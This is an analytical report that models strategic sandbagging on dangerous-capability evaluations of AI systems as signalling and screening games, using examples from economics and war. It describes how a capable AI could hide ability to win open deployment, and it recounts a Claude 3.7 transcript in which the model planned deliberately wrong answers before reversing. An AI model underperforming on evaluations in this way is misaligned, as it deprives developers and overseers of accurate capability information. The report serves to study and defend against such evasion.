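# Capability sandbagging on AI evaluations as a signalling and screening game

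## Capability evaluations, sandbagging and games with hidden information

Capability sandbagging is strategic underperformance on a test of what an AI system can do. The tests discussed here measure dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers use the results to decide how widely to release a system and under what safeguards, so a system that scores below its real ability may be released with too few restrictions. Economists have long used games with hidden information to model situations like this, where one side knows something that the other has to infer from behaviour.

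### How a score becomes a deployment decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some evaluations resemble exams, such as the WMDP benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Others have the model carry out a practical task, for instance in a simulated company network, and score how far it gets. The evaluator is whoever runs the test and acts on the result, whether the developer, an outside auditor or a government institute. It compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has promised extra precautions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

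One of them is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google published version 3.1 in April 2026, and it was still the latest version in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). For each kind of severe harm, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause it and defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of abilities the model would need. Three of the five levels concern misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, large-scale manipulation), and two concern accelerating or automating AI research. Two lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, cover harm that is significant but not severe.

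Google assesses each new frontier model against these levels before its first external deployment, not counting low-risk trials. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close the model is to each level. Google also sets an alert threshold for each critical level, meant to trigger early enough that a model cannot reach the level before the next full assessment.

If the model has reached no critical level, Google deems it an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it should lack the abilities that the harmful scenarios require. If the model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google has to build and test safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. Google can then release the model externally only after an internal governance body has accepted the remaining risk.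 Google also recommends stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

If the evaluations overstate a model's ability, more testing follows and someone will probably notice the error, but a model whose ability is understated skips the later stages, because Google assesses remaining risk only for models that have reached a capability level. A low score on one test would not decide whether a model has reached a level, since Google also draws on expert judgement, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. For the AI-research levels, it may also consider how much its own research has sped up. But the evaluations are central to the finding, and models found to be below every level get the least further checking.

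A high capability rating can lead to severe restrictions on a model's release. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards for release. Two months later the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Google likewise limited Gemini 4 Argon at launch to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's cybersecurity skill, as The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

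### What counts as sandbagging

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) gives the standard definition of sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". A system underperforms when it shows less ability than it has. The usual working definition of the ability it has is the best performance anyone can get from it with the best available elicitation. Elicitation is any effort to bring out full performance, through better prompts, tools or further training. Underperformance is strategic when it happens because somebody stands to gain from it.

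The developer may be the one sandbagging. The usual comparison is Volkswagen, which fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. The case of interest here is an AI system that underperforms as part of its own strategy. The experiments in *AI Sandbagging* establish only that language models can underperform selectively when researchers prompt or train them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into AI scheming, also emphasises this limitation.

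Four other things produce misleading or disappointing test results, and people often take them for sandbagging.

Real inability is the simplest case. A model that fails a virology exam because it knows no virology has no gap between shown and actual ability. But its score may be indistinguishable from that of a model that knows the answers and withholds them. Most of the difficulty in studying sandbagging comes from this resemblance.

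Open refusal also lowers a score, since a model that declines to discuss how to grow a pathogen earns no marks for the question. But the evaluator can see the refusal in the transcript, so they know that the zero carries no information about ability, and they can test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. A sandbagging model instead gives a wrong answer that looks like an honest attempt.

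Weak elicitation is a failure by the tester that leaves a gap between measured and actual capability, without anyone exploiting it. In the public change log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) gives an example from October 2024 in which some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N (drawing several answers and keeping the best one) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in steps before it answers). Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial shortfall to be low. Google likewise warns that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting a capability than the company put into assessing it. Accidents of training can have a similar effect. If a model's training data include many transcripts of weaker models failing a particular benchmark, it may reproduce their wrong answers with no strategy involved. Like sandbagging, all of these leave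 a capability unrecorded, but an ordinary shortfall tends to shrink as the tester improves, while a sandbagging model may adapt to those improvements.

Sandbagging is also confused with feigning good values. A capability evaluation tests whether a system *can* do something, such as break into a server, while an alignment evaluation tests whether it *would*. A badly disposed system has reason to look weak on the first and well-behaved on the second, but only the first is sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a wider definition, which includes deliberate underperformance during "alignment phases" as well as during evaluation, and describes sandbagging models as acting more cautiously than they really are. The narrower definition is more useful for analysis because the two pretences call for different evidence. An evaluator can disprove feigned weakness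 by getting the model to perform the task once, but a single good action doesn't show whether the model's good values are real.

### Why a low score could pay

An evaluation score measures an AI's ability, but the evaluator also uses it to decide whether to release the system, who gets access to it, and whether to retrain it first. This second use gives any system whose behaviour is sensitive to its later treatment a possible reason to aim for a particular score. No system would gain anything by distorting the score if it were only a measurement.

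*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes older cases of products that behaved differently under test. Some smartphones carry software that raises their performance while a common benchmark is running. HP printers accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a later update. People planned the deception in these cases. The paper also reproduces a transcript from Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, which had been given documentation stating that a high biology score would prevent deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give enough wrong answers to stay below the 50 per cent limit. It then reconsidered, decided that the situation was a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers. One transcript can't show how common such reasoning is, but this one shows a model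 initially planning its answers around the consequences of a high score, as it must for the incentive to sandbag to work.

An AI also has an incentive to sandbag only if it has a preference about what happens after the test. If it is indifferent between wide release and a locked server, it gains nothing from a low score. Whether current systems have stable preferences of that kind is an empirical question, which developers treat as open enough to investigate. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a research focus, and the chapter on weapons risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes the heading "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

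### The golfer and the handicap

Golf has the same problem, also called sandbagging. A handicap is the number of strokes a player may subtract from their score, so that weak and strong players can compete on level terms. It depends on the player's past submitted scores, so a strong player who submits bad ones gets extra strokes and a better chance of winning prizes.

A simplified golf club has two kinds of member. Strong members take 80 strokes to play the course and deserve a handicap of 8; weak members take 92 and deserve 20. The *players* of the game are the golfer and the club's committee. The golfer's *type* is the fact that the committee cannot see, in this case true skill. The committee knows from experience that three in ten new members are strong, and this is its *prior belief* about any newcomer.

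Now a newcomer hands in a card of 92. The committee revises its prior into an *updated belief*, and the correct revision depends on what strong golfers do:

- If they all play honestly, only a weak golfer can produce a 92, and the probability that the newcomer is strong falls from 30 per cent to zero.
- If half of them throw shots away, then out of 100 newcomers 15 are strong players with a false 92 and 70 are weak players with a true one. The probability is 15/85, or about 18 per cent.
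- If all of them throw shots away, everyone hands in a 92. The probability stays at 30 per cent, and the committee has learned nothing from the card.

An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies and beliefs in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, and in which the beliefs fit what each type really does. Universal honesty is not an equilibrium, because as long as the committee trusts every card, a strong golfer can gain 12 strokes by faking a 92. It is an equilibrium for all the strong golfers to hide their ability. A committee that cannot tell its members apart, and wants the fairest single number, gives everybody the average handicap of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 20 = 16.4, and a strong golfer who revealed their ability would drop to 8. The weak golfers lose 3.6 strokes and have no remedy, because they cannot play a good round at will and a strong golfer can imitate any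 bad round they play.

This outcome is a *pooling* equilibrium, in which different types behave alike. In a *separating* equilibrium, behaviour reveals the type. The club might reach one if low scores also earned a place on its team and strong golfers valued that place more than the handicap strokes.

So far the golfer has moved first and the committee has drawn its inference afterwards, which makes this a *signalling* game. In a *screening* game, the uninformed side moves first by announcing a rule. Suppose the committee offers two competitions, one with a large prize and no handicaps, the other with a small prize and the usual handicaps. Strong golfers enter the first, where they have a real chance of winning, and weak golfers enter the second. The committee then learns from the entry lists which golfers are strong. But the scheme depends on *commitment*, the committee's ability to bind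 itself in advance. If strong golfers suspect that the committee will later use the lists to cut their handicaps, they have a reason to hide their ability again.

In the AI version, the system under test corresponds to the golfer, the evaluator to the committee, and lighter restrictions to the extra strokes. The AI's type includes both its capability and its preferences, since a capable system with nothing to gain by hiding its ability would show what it can do. Kovařík and colleagues describe a minimal game of this sort, about compliance rather than capability. The evaluator tests one copy of an AI and then decides whether to deploy another. If the evaluator does not deploy, both sides get 0. After deployment, a misaligned AI gets 1 for taking its preferred action, and the evaluator gets 1 or −1 depending on what the AI does.

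A calculation in the same paper shows how much the result depends on the assumption about behaviour. A company initially considers its coding assistant equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks, whether or not it was being tested. After 1,000 tests with no insecure code, the odds of misalignment are 0.99 to the power of 1,000, which is less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can recognise the tests and behaves well in all of them, the same 1,000 results leave the odds even.

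Saying that an AI "wants" wide release or "chooses" a low score means that it behaves as if it were pursuing that end. Kovařík and colleagues stress that the analysis doesn't require consciousness, desires or true understanding. They compare this to weeds that came to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different. The resemblance deceives farmers even though no weed has reasoned about it.

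The golf club can do little more than watch its members play and adjust its rules. An AI evaluator can also copy the AI, test the copies thousands of times, retrain them and examine their internal workings. The analysis therefore covers two questions. The first is under what rules and payoffs an AI gains nothing by hiding a capability. The second is which tests let the evaluator detect hiding when the AI still benefits from it.

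## Signalling: what a low score tells the evaluator

An evaluator who sees a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation has to judge whether the system lacks the ability or is hiding it. The right judgement depends on how often capable systems hide their ability, which in turn depends on how evaluators respond to low scores. Modelling this as a signalling game lets us solve for the systems' behaviour and the evaluators' response together.

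The game below is an illustration original to this report. It models the incentive to hide capability, leaves out almost everything else about real evaluations, and uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A game with two types

An AI system has a dangerous capability with probability p. The system knows whether it has the capability, while the evaluator knows only p. A capable system can score high or low on the evaluation; an incapable system can only score low. The evaluator sees the score and then either deploys the system openly or restricts it. The payoffs are:

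- Restriction gives the evaluator 0, whatever the system's type.
- Open deployment gives the evaluator B if the system is incapable and −C if it is capable. B is the value of releasing a useful and harmless product. C is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous one, less whatever good it does.
- A capable system gains V from open deployment and nothing from restriction. Hiding costs it k, which might be the reward it would have earned for doing well. Any risk of detection and punishment would add to this cost, but the game leaves that out for now.

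The incapable system has no decision to make, so its payoffs don't affect the result.

The game includes the harm C because a model that hides its ability may lead developers to underestimate the damage it can do, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out.

The rule about who can score what assumes *one-sided imitation*, meaning that a capable system can pass for a less capable one, but not the reverse. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a general theory of incentives for AI agents on this asymmetry. They treat capability as a kind of certificate that its holder can withhold but nobody can forge. This determines which types each system can claim to be. In the two-type game, the capable system can claim to be either type, while the incapable system can claim only its own.

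The assumption holds almost exactly for practical tasks, since a model that can write a working exploit can also write a broken one, while a model that can't write a working exploit has none to submit. It holds less well for multiple-choice tests, where a model can earn some marks by guessing. But with four options per question, the chance of guessing ten out of ten is about one in a million, so a weak model is very unlikely to guess its way to a high score on a long enough test.

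### Three outcomes

A high score proves that the system is capable, so the evaluator always restricts after one. After a low score the evaluator needs a probability that the system is capable, written here as q. Open deployment is then worth (1 − q)B − qC on average, which is positive only if q is below

p\* = B/(B + C).

The threshold belief p\* is the highest probability of a hidden capability at which the evaluator would still deploy. If the harm is nine times the benefit, p\* is 10 per cent.

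Suppose capable systems hide with probability h. Out of all systems, a share ph are capable and score low, and a share 1 − p are incapable and score low, so

q = ph/(ph + 1 − p).

The probability that a low-scoring system is capable ranges from 0, when no capable system hides its ability, to p, the probability before the test, when all of them do. A low score therefore never makes the evaluator more worried.

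If k exceeds V, a capable system loses more by hiding its capability than it gains from open deployment, so every capable system scores high. Only incapable systems score low, and the evaluator deploys them. This is a separating equilibrium, and the test works as its designers intended.

If k is below V and p is below p\*, every capable system hides. All the scores are then low, so q equals p, which is small enough for the evaluator to deploy. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour, so this is a pooling equilibrium.

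When k is below V but p is above p\*, neither of these patterns can last. If all capable systems hid, a low score would leave the evaluator with a belief above the threshold, it would restrict, and hiding would have cost k for nothing. If none of them hid, the evaluator would trust low scores and a capable system could gain V − k by faking one. The equilibrium lies in between, with each side behaving unpredictably enough to leave the other indifferent. Capable systems hide just often enough to bring q down to p\*, and setting ph/(ph + 1 − p) equal to B/(B + C) gives

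h = (1 − p)B/(pC).

The evaluator in turn deploys after a low score with probability k/V, at which the expected gain from hiding equals its cost.

| Condition | Capable system | Evaluator after a low score | Evaluator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| k > V | Always scores high | Deploys | (1 − p)B |
| k < V and p < p\* | Always hides | Deploys | (1 − p)B − pC |
| k < V and p > p\* | Hides with probability (1 − p)B/(pC) | Deploys with probability k/V | 0 |

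Away from the exact boundaries, each case has only one equilibrium. Many signalling games have several because players can hold different beliefs about a move that nobody makes. Here a high score proves capability even if no system ever produces one, so the evaluator can draw only one conclusion from it.

With B = 1, C = 9, V = 1 and k = 0.2, p\* is 0.1 and a capable system gives up little by hiding relative to what it can gain. If 5 per cent of systems are capable, all the capable ones hide and the evaluator deploys every system. If 30 per cent are capable, each capable system hides with probability 0.7/(0.3 × 9), or about 26 per cent, and the evaluator deploys 20 per cent of the systems that score low.

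The mixed outcome can arise without any AI choosing at random. The 26 per cent can equally be the share of capable models that training happened to leave with a disposition to hide, as long as the evaluator can't tell which models those are.

The formula for how often capable systems hide contains neither V nor k. If V doubles to 2, they still hide 26 per cent of the time, but the evaluator deploys after 10 per cent of low scores instead of 20. In this region, a stronger motive to hide therefore makes the evaluator more suspicious of low scores, which harms harmless systems because more of them are restricted.

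### What the test is worth

An evaluator with no test would act on p alone, deploying when p is below p\* and restricting otherwise. That is the right baseline for judging the test.

If 5 per cent of systems are capable, an evaluator without a test would deploy every system and earn an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 per system. Adding the test doesn't change this result, because every system scores low and the evaluator still deploys them all. If capable systems scored honestly, the evaluator would restrict them and earn an average of 0.95 per system.

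When 30 per cent of systems are capable, without a test the evaluator restricts every system and gets a payoff of 0. The test now produces some high scores, so it looks informative. Of 1,000 systems, 300 are capable, and about 222 of these score high and are restricted. The other 78 score low, as do the 700 incapable systems. The evaluator deploys a fifth of these 778 low scorers, or 140 harmless systems and about 16 dangerous ones. The harmless systems add 140 to its payoff and the dangerous ones subtract 140, so its average payoff is again 0, compared with 0.70 if no system had sandbagged.

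Whenever capable systems are better off hiding, the evaluator in this game does no better than it would without a test. At p = 0.3 the test does identify 222 capable systems, but an evaluator without the test would have restricted those too. The test could help only by letting the evaluator clear harmless systems, and the harm from the capable systems hidden among them cancels that gain.

This result depends on every capable system benefiting from open deployment. Suppose instead that only one in five of the 300 capable systems would gain by hiding its capability. Then 240 score high, and the 760 low scorers include 60 capable systems, or 7.9 per cent. That is below the 10 per cent threshold, so the evaluator deploys all the low scorers and earns 700 − 540 = 160, or 0.16 per system instead of 0. The test regains some value, but only from the capable systems that answer honestly, since the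 60 that hide are all deployed.

### Spence's workers want to look able

In the best-known signalling model, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the incentive is to appear more capable rather than less. An employer cannot see workers' productivity before hiring them, but can see their education. Less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. An education level of y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2.

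Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached education level y and 1 to everybody else. Reaching that level raises any worker's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker y, so they won't do it if y is above 1. It costs a more productive worker y/2, so they will do it if y is below 2. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education adds nothing to productivity in this example. Spence points out that a signal can distinguish people only if it costs more capable people less, because everybody would make the same choice if they all faced the same cost.

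As in Spence's model, separation in the AI game requires that imitators lose more than they gain by imitating. This means y > 1 for Spence's less productive worker and k > V for a capable AI. The evaluator has less control over this condition than the employer does. An employer worried about imitators can ask for a harder degree, but a harder exam doesn't deter a system that intends to fail, because the system loses nothing when the questions get more difficult and, if anything, its failure looks more natural.

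In Spence's model, more productive workers can set themselves apart by getting education that less productive workers find harder to get. An incapable AI can't set itself apart through its test answers, because a capable system can give any answer that the incapable one can.

### Why silence does not give the capable system away

Economists have a well-known argument that hiding information should fail even without costly signals. If the audience assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent, those with good evidence will show it, and only those with the worst evidence will stay silent.

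Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain what economists call *unravelling*. A seller offers a closed box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. He knows the number and cannot legally lie about it, but he may be vague. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, or he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers will pay only for the lowest number consistent with his statement, the seller does best to state the true number.

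Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product, each of which he may report or conceal but not misreport. In every equilibrium where the buyer draws an inference from every report and acts on it, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. The buyer's "extreme skepticism" is enough to force disclosure.

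A low score on a capability evaluation looks a lot like silence, but the evaluator can't apply the same reasoning and assume the worst, because a model that really is weak has no way to prove it. Suppose the apple buyers now want an empty box, and the seller can take apples out and put them on the table, but nobody may look inside. The seller can prove that the box held at least three apples by taking out three. If the seller takes out none, the box could still hold any number, so an honest seller with an empty box can't answer the buyers' suspicion.

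The evaluator is in the same position as these buyers. Deploying openly is safe only if the system lacks the capability, but a test can prove only that the capability is present. Unravelling requires the player at the good end of the scale to produce evidence, which exposes the next one down. In the AI game that player is the incapable system, which has no evidence that it is incapable, while the capable system has evidence of its capability but an incentive to hide it.

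*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this limit for behavioural testing in general. It concerns discrimination (which inputs a system can tell apart), a precondition for being able to do a task. An evaluator that can distinguish two inputs can expose a system that falsely claims to distinguish them by testing it on both. But a system that falsely claims it can't distinguish them can behave exactly like one that can't, and then no behavioural test will refute the claim. The theorems show that a perfect imitation exists, but leave open whether a particular model could compute it. The model would also need to know how the weaker system behaves. An evaluator might find differences if the imitation is imperfect, but a difference alone doesn't prove concealment, since some other honest system could behave that way.

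Milgrom also identifies a weak point in the unravelling argument, which assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests, but doesn't explore, a model in which the buyer doesn't know how much data the salesman has. An evaluator facing a possible sandbagger can't verify the equivalent statement, "I have shown everything I can do".

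Accounting researchers later took up the case that Milgrom set aside. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move their firm's share price. One answer is that a manager may have no forecast, so investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is uninformed or withholding bad news. The result is partial disclosure, in which managers reveal good news but can keep bad news to themselves. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) also finds this.

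A sandbagging AI hides among incapable systems in much the same way. But company managers with good news can disclose it, which shrinks the silent group and makes investors more suspicious of those who remain. An incapable AI can't prove that it is incapable, so all the harmless systems stay in the low-scoring group and make the dangerous ones harder to identify.

### Feigned weakness in war

In a crisis that could lead to war, a state normally wants to look strong because an opponent who fears it will concede more. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) shows why a strong state may sometimes pretend to be weak, and he too calls this sandbagging.

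His main example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American commanders saw no large mobilisation and concluded that China was unlikely to intervene in force. In late November they estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them along mountain roads and hiding them by day. The counter-attack defeated the American-led offensive. An open deployment might have deterred that offensive, but it would have exposed the troops to air attack and given the other side time to prepare.

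In Slantchev's model, one state demands a share of something in dispute, and the other either accepts or goes to war. The second state can mobilise extra forces, but this is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. A strong state that makes a large demand reveals its strength. It gets better terms if the other side accepts, but faces a prepared enemy if the other side refuses. It can instead copy a weak state's small demand, which gets it less in a settlement but leaves its enemy unprepared if war comes.

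Let p be the probability that the state is strong, and q the belief above which its opponent mobilises. When p is above q, and the risks of war don't drive weak states to demand even less, the model has equilibria in which a strong state feigns weakness with probability

(1 − p)q/[p(1 − q)].

Replacing q with the evaluator's threshold B/(B + C) turns this into (1 − p)B/(pC), the same probability with which a capable AI hides. The formulas agree because in both games imitation happens just often enough to keep the opponent's belief at the threshold between relaxing and taking precautions.

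One of Slantchev's odder results also holds in the AI game. When mobilising against a strong enemy becomes more valuable, strong states feign weakness less often, because the opponent needs less suspicion to mobilise. Likewise, if the harm C rises from 9 to 19, the evaluator's threshold falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and at p = 0.3 capable systems hide about 12 per cent of the time instead of 26.

Two differences limit the comparison. Slantchev's strong state can gain from being recognised as strong, whereas the capable AI in the two-type game gains nothing from a high score beyond saving k. A weak state is also able to make a large demand, but holds back because it fears the war that might follow, while an incapable AI cannot produce a high score. The Korean case illustrates the theory but does not test it. Slantchev acknowledges that historians intensely debate why Washington misread the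 Chinese threat, and some hold that China wanted the fight.

### Distrusting every low score

If a low score can't prove that a system is incapable, the evaluator might distrust all low scores and restrict every system it tests. No system with a concealed capability could then be openly deployed.

This also restricts harmless systems, and how much that matters depends on p. If 5 per cent of systems are capable, then with the payoffs used earlier, the evaluator would restrict 1,000 systems to stop 50. It would avoid harm worth 450 and give up benefits worth 950. Milgrom's buyer can be extremely sceptical because an honest salesman responds by showing his data. An incapable system has no equivalent response here, so it stays under suspicion however long the testing goes on.

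When 30 per cent of systems are capable, restricting every low scorer gives the evaluator an average payoff of 0, the same as the mixed equilibrium, but this policy is hard to sustain. Under it, a capable system that hides its ability loses 0.2 and gains nothing, so it may as well score high. The remaining low scorers are then all harmless, and the evaluator does better by releasing them. Once it does, capable systems gain from hiding again. Only an evaluator that could commit to a rule before seeing the scores could avoid this cycle.

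Treating weakness as a sign of concealment is a worse mistake. Mahran analyses a test in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. Suppose a detector counts failure on this test as evidence of concealment. If the evaluator tries every input, the detector flags every system that honestly draws fewer distinctions than the evaluator, but never flags a stronger system that hides its extra ability by performing exactly at the evaluator's level. Mahran recommends including honestly weak models in any trial of a concealment detector, because a trial with only concealing models can't reveal these false positives.

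The case for distrust is strongest when the possible harm is enormous. If C were 999 times B, the threshold p\* would be one in a thousand, and the evaluator should restrict any system unless there are very good grounds for thinking it incapable. If every capable system would hide its ability, a low score can't supply those grounds, so they have to come from somewhere else.

Spence calls characteristics that an applicant can alter, such as education, "signals", and those an applicant can't alter "indices". An AI can alter its score, but it generally can't alter its size, how much computing power went into training it, or whether its training data contained any virology. An evaluator can use these facts to set a separate p for each class of system, without relying on the system's cooperation.

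Suppose, for example, that the 30 per cent average combines two equally common classes: small models, of which 2 per cent are capable, and large ones, of which 58 per cent are. The evaluator can deploy the small models, for a payoff of 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80 on each, and restrict the large ones. Its average payoff rises from 0 to 0.40 without any test. But this gain depends on the two percentages being accurate, and an evaluator that estimated them from the scores of earlier models would be relying on results that those models might have faked.

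## Screening: deployment rules announced before the evaluation

In the two-type game, the evaluator decides what to do with a system only after seeing its score, and capable systems can exploit that. Suppose instead that the evaluator announces a deployment rule before the test and cannot change it afterwards.

With the same numbers as before (B = 1, C = 9, V = 1 and k = 0.2), suppose the evaluator promises to restrict every system that scores high and to give each system that scores low a 20 per cent chance of open deployment, decided by lottery. A capable system that hides its ability loses 0.2 by doing so and gains a 20 per cent chance of something worth 1, so it only breaks even. If the evaluator sets the chance slightly below 20 per cent, hiding leaves the system worse off, and capable systems do best to show their ability.

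If 30 per cent of systems are capable, the evaluator restricts 300 out of every 1,000 and deploys 140 of the 700 harmless ones. It earns 0.14 per system instead of 0, because the low scorers no longer include dangerous systems.

The promise is hard to keep because, once every capable system has scored high, the evaluator must hold back 560 systems it knows are harmless.

When only 5 per cent of systems are capable, this promise is a mistake. It earns the evaluator 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 per system, against 0.50 from letting every capable system hide and deploying everything. A better promise exists, though. Let L be the chance of open deployment after a low score and H the chance after a high one. A capable system gets HV by showing its ability and LV − k by hiding it, so it will show it as long as

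L − H ≤ k/V.

The evaluator can deploy low scorers at a higher rate than high scorers, but only up to this limit, which is 20 percentage points here. At p = 0.05 its best rule is to deploy every low scorer and 80 per cent of high scorers. Out of 1,000 systems, it deploys all 950 harmless ones and 40 of the 50 dangerous ones, and earns 950 − 360 = 590, or 0.59 per system. But the evaluator has to release systems it has just found to be dangerous, and a regulator is unlikely to accept that.

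If hiding costs nothing, the limit becomes L ≤ H, and the evaluator cannot treat low scorers any better than high scorers. Even if it commits to a rule in advance, it can then do no better than deploy everything or restrict everything, as it would without a test. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, among others, on when voluntary disclosure can produce the same result as a committed rule.

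### Insurance policies that sort their buyers

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, analyse a subtler way to screen than a lottery. Insurers who can't tell risky customers from safe ones offer a choice of policies, and the customers sort themselves by which policy they choose.

In an example with invented numbers, every customer has savings of 100 that an accident would wipe out. High-risk customers have a 50% chance of an accident and low-risk customers have a 10% chance, but only the customers know which kind they are. At prices that just cover the expected payout, full insurance costs 50 for a high-risk customer and 10 for a low-risk one. If an insurer sold full insurance for 10 to anyone who claimed to be low-risk, everyone would make that claim.

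The insurer can limit the amount of cheap cover instead. It offers full cover for 50, and also a small policy that costs 2 and pays out 20. Suppose customers value a sum of money at its square root, which makes them averse to risk. Full cover leaves a high-risk customer with 50 for certain, which they value at √50, or 7.07. The small policy leaves them with either 98 or 18, with equal probability, and the average of √98 and √18 is also 7.07. They therefore gain nothing by posing as low-risk, but would be tempted to if the insurer offered any more cheap cover. Low-risk customers clearly prefer the small policy, which they value at 9.33, compared with 7.07 for full cover.

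The low-risk customers are worse off under this arrangement. They would buy full cover for 10 if they could prove that their risk is low, but they can insure only a fifth of their savings. Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that the high-risk customers gain nothing from this loss, because they get the same policy they would if they were the only customers. The AI lottery wastes value in the same way, because the evaluator holds back 560 harmless systems without making the capable systems any better off.

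In a competitive insurance market, if all customers bought the same policy, a rival could attract the low-risk ones by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. If insurers instead sell each risk group its own policy, and high-risk customers are rare enough, a rival can attract both groups with a single policy. Rothschild and Stiglitz conclude that such a market may have no equilibrium. An evaluator that sets the deployment rule alone has no rivals, so it avoids this problem.

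### Claims that only some types can make

Unlike an insurance customer, who can pose as either type, an AI can pose only as a weaker one. Economists call a setting *partially verifiable* when a player's true type limits which types it can claim to be. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) brought this idea into mechanism design, the study of which rules lead self-interested players to a desired outcome.

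Mechanism designers rely heavily on a result called the revelation principle, which applies when every type can claim to be any other. In that case, anything a designer can achieve with a more elaborate rule, such as one with many rounds of messages and conditions, they can also achieve by asking players for their types under a rule that gives them no reason to lie. The designer can therefore ignore the more elaborate rules.

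Green and Laffont found that the principle can fail under partial verification. Strausz (2017) restates their example in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*. Three types, A, B and C, all want a prize. A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, but A cannot pass for C. The designer wants to give the prize to B and C and keep it from A. It can do this by rewarding only those who present themselves as C, because B will pose as C and A cannot. A rule under which every type reports truthfully would also have to reward those who present themselves as B, and A would then claim to be B.

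The example works because imitation is not transitive. A can pass for B and B can pass for C, but A cannot pass for C. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) credits Kephart and Conitzer with the result that, in its setting, the revelation principle holds if and only if imitation is transitive. Where the principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

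Bergemann and colleagues assume that capability is transitive, which they consider a fairly strong but reasonable assumption. If a strong model can do everything a middling one can, it can also copy the middling model's imitation of a weak one. But a strong model might imitate a middling model convincingly and still make mistakes that no really weak model would make. If the middling model could still pass for the weak one, imitation would not be transitive, as in Green and Laffont's example, and an evaluator might do better with a rule that relied on some systems lying.

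*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies tests that anyone can fail on purpose without a direct penalty. In its simplest example, one type always passes if it tries and the other always fails. The designer can reserve a prize for the type that passes but not for the type that fails, because the able type would fail deliberately to get it. Open deployment after a low score is also a prize for failing, so a capable model could get it by deliberately scoring low.

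Ball and Kattwinkel also show that the problem disappears if the able type can skip the test but cannot fake a failure. The designer then gives the prize to those who try and fail, and withholds it from those who skip. In AI testing, skipping corresponds to an open refusal.

### Honest reports and obedient actions

An insurer's screening problem ends when the customer chooses a policy, but an AI system still has to act after the evaluator has classified it, and its hidden abilities affect what it can do. Bergemann and colleagues therefore require a deployment rule to ensure that the system is both honest in the evaluation and obedient afterwards.

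In the general model, the evaluator first commits to a rule. The AI then reports its type and receives a recommended course of action, along with rewards or prohibitions attached to particular actions. After learning something about its situation, it acts. The report is anything the evaluator observes before deployment and uses to decide how to treat the system, such as an evaluation score, a request for permission, an answer in an interview or a record of behaviour during a trial period.

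The deployment rule has to prevent what Bergemann and colleagues call *double deviations*, in which an AI misreports its type and then disobeys the recommendation it receives. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a coding system can't write working exploits, gives it broad access to a company's network and asks it to delete old files. An honest weak system could do little harm with that access, but a strong system that hid its ability could break into other machines instead of deleting the files.

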